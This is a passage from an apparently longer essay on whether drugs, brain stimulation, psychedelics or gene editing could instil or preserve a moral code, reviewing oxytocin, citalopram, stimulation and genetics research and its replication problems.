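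Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real electric shocks rather than hypothetical cases. People on a placebo would pay about 35p to spare themselves a shock and 44p to spare a stranger one. On citalopram the amounts were about 60p and 73p. The drug raised both by roughly two-thirds, so it seems to have made people more averse to pain in general without making them noticeably more altruistic. Levodopa, which increases the brain's supply of dopamine, reduced altruism, according to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*.

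About 13 per cent of American adults were taking antidepressants in 2015–2018, and many of these drugs were similar to citalopram. If these drugs greatly changed people's moral codes, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked more promising. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and co-authors reported on a game in which investors could send money to a stranger who was free to keep it. After a nasal spray of oxytocin, 13 of 29 investors sent the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 after a placebo. But according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022), six studies had failed to replicate the effect by 2015. In 2020 researchers including the original senior author reported a much larger study, with 677 participants, and concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust was no longer tenable.

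Another early experiment measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing intimate details about themselves. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two repeats of the experiment, which ruled out a large effect but not a small one. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* points out that the original experiment wasn't double-blind, so the experimenters could have influenced the result.

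Even if oxytocin does work, it may strengthen the wrong loyalties. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* describes three experiments by Carsten De Dreu and co-authors in which people could use their money to benefit their own group or to compete with another. Those who had taken oxytocin were more trusting and generous towards their own group but no more hostile towards the other. In a later experiment by De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012), oxytocin made men less cooperative towards a rival group when vulnerable members of their own group needed protection. If two expeditions with hungry members claimed the same coast, the hormone might make each defend its claim more fiercely.

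These findings are mixed too. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one study in which the hormone increased empathy for outsiders' pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups weren't competing. Given the failed replications on trust, no single result deserves much weight.

### Electric currents and psychedelics

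Brain stimulation seems to change how readily people follow a norm without changing the norm itself. In 2013 Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr passed a weak current through the scalps of people who were deciding how much money to share. Increasing activity in one area at the front of the brain made people share more when the other person could punish them, but less when nobody could. Reducing activity there had the opposite effects. In Kelman's terms, the same current strengthened compliance and weakened voluntary good conduct. The stimulation didn't change what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected.

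*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), a review, finds that stimulation affects particular capacities rather than morality as a whole, and not always in the desired direction. More empathy, for example, might make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards its enemies. The effects of a single session usually fade within hours.

Philosophers have recently turned to psychedelic drugs, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments. These drugs are relevant because their effects may last. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and co-authors reported that people who had a mystical experience on psilocybin still scored higher for openness more than a year later. The study was small, and people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. Even if the result is right, greater openness may be the opposite of what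 a permanent code needs, since it includes an interest in new ideas.

### A disposition is not a rule

These treatments all act on dispositions, such as empathy, caution or trust. Dispositions affect how strongly people respond, but people still have to know what to do. Persson and Savulescu accept this about sympathy, which they say focuses too much on suffering close at hand and has to be guided by sound judgment. Someone could be extremely empathetic and still not know that the first expedition may claim ten kilometres of coast. She would have to learn the figure from other people, who might have learned it wrongly.

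Nobody knows how to write a rule like that directly into a brain. The closest work is a 2013 experiment on mice by Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and co-authors. They tagged the brain cells that were active while a mouse explored one box, then used light to reactivate those cells while shocking the mouse in a different box. The mouse later froze with fear in the first box, where it had never been shocked. The experiment required genetically altered cells and optical fibres in the brain, and it only attached fear to a memory the mouse already had. A rule about property involves the concepts of arriving, owning and being first, and researchers can't yet locate such concepts in a human brain precisely enough to edit them.

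Electrodes implanted deep in the brain help many people with Parkinson's disease, but sometimes change their mood or make them more impulsive. Most of these effects fade when a doctor switches the device off. So an implant might restrain a person's aggression, but it would need power, maintenance and someone to choose its settings.

A treatment could still protect the content of a code indirectly, by making people more conformist. In the earlier model of conformist transmission, a rival norm with an advantage of 0.4 could spread because the strength of conformity was only 0.3. If a drug raised that strength to 0.45, the rival would die out while it was rare. The drug would protect a bad code just as well, and people taking it would be less likely to notice that the code was bad. If the drug instead made people conform to trusted individuals, as the title of the oxytocin review suggests, those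 individuals would have a great deal of influence over the code.

### What children would inherit

Children don't inherit the effects of a pill. Citalopram leaves the body within about a week, so people would have to keep taking it. A code that depended on a daily dose would need almost three trillion doses a year for eight billion people. Whoever controlled the factories could weaken the code by closing them, or change its followers' dispositions by altering the formula.

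Most current gene-editing treatments wouldn't solve this, because they edit cells in the blood or liver, and these changes don't pass to children. Changes made to an embryo can be inherited. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Although he targeted a single gene with a known function, he didn't produce exactly the change he intended.

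Moral dispositions are much harder to target. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, a 2011 study, linked variants of one gene to people's answers to moral dilemmas. Researchers had also linked that gene to depression. In 2019 Richard Border and co-authors tested it and 17 other commonly studied candidate genes in samples of up to 443,264 people, and found them no more closely related to depression than genes chosen at random. Personality seems to depend on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and most of them probably affect other traits too. Nobody today could safely edit thousands of places in an embryo or predict what kind of person would result.

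If someone found the right edits, DNA would preserve them far better than teaching preserves a norm. A given letter of DNA changes about once in 80 million transmissions from parent to child, far below the limit for a taught norm of one error in 58,000 lessons. Ignoring natural selection, about 99.95 per cent of lineages would still have a particular edited letter after a million years, or some 40,000 generations.

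Natural selection could undo the edit, though. Among eight billion births, chance mutation would reverse any particular edit in dozens of children. If a reversed version made people slightly more selfish and left them with 1 per cent more surviving children on average, it would spread from one person in a million to half the population in about 35,000 years. Parents could deliberately reverse the edit much sooner. They might not want to if the edit had made them value it, but even then their children would have to learn the land rule from someone.
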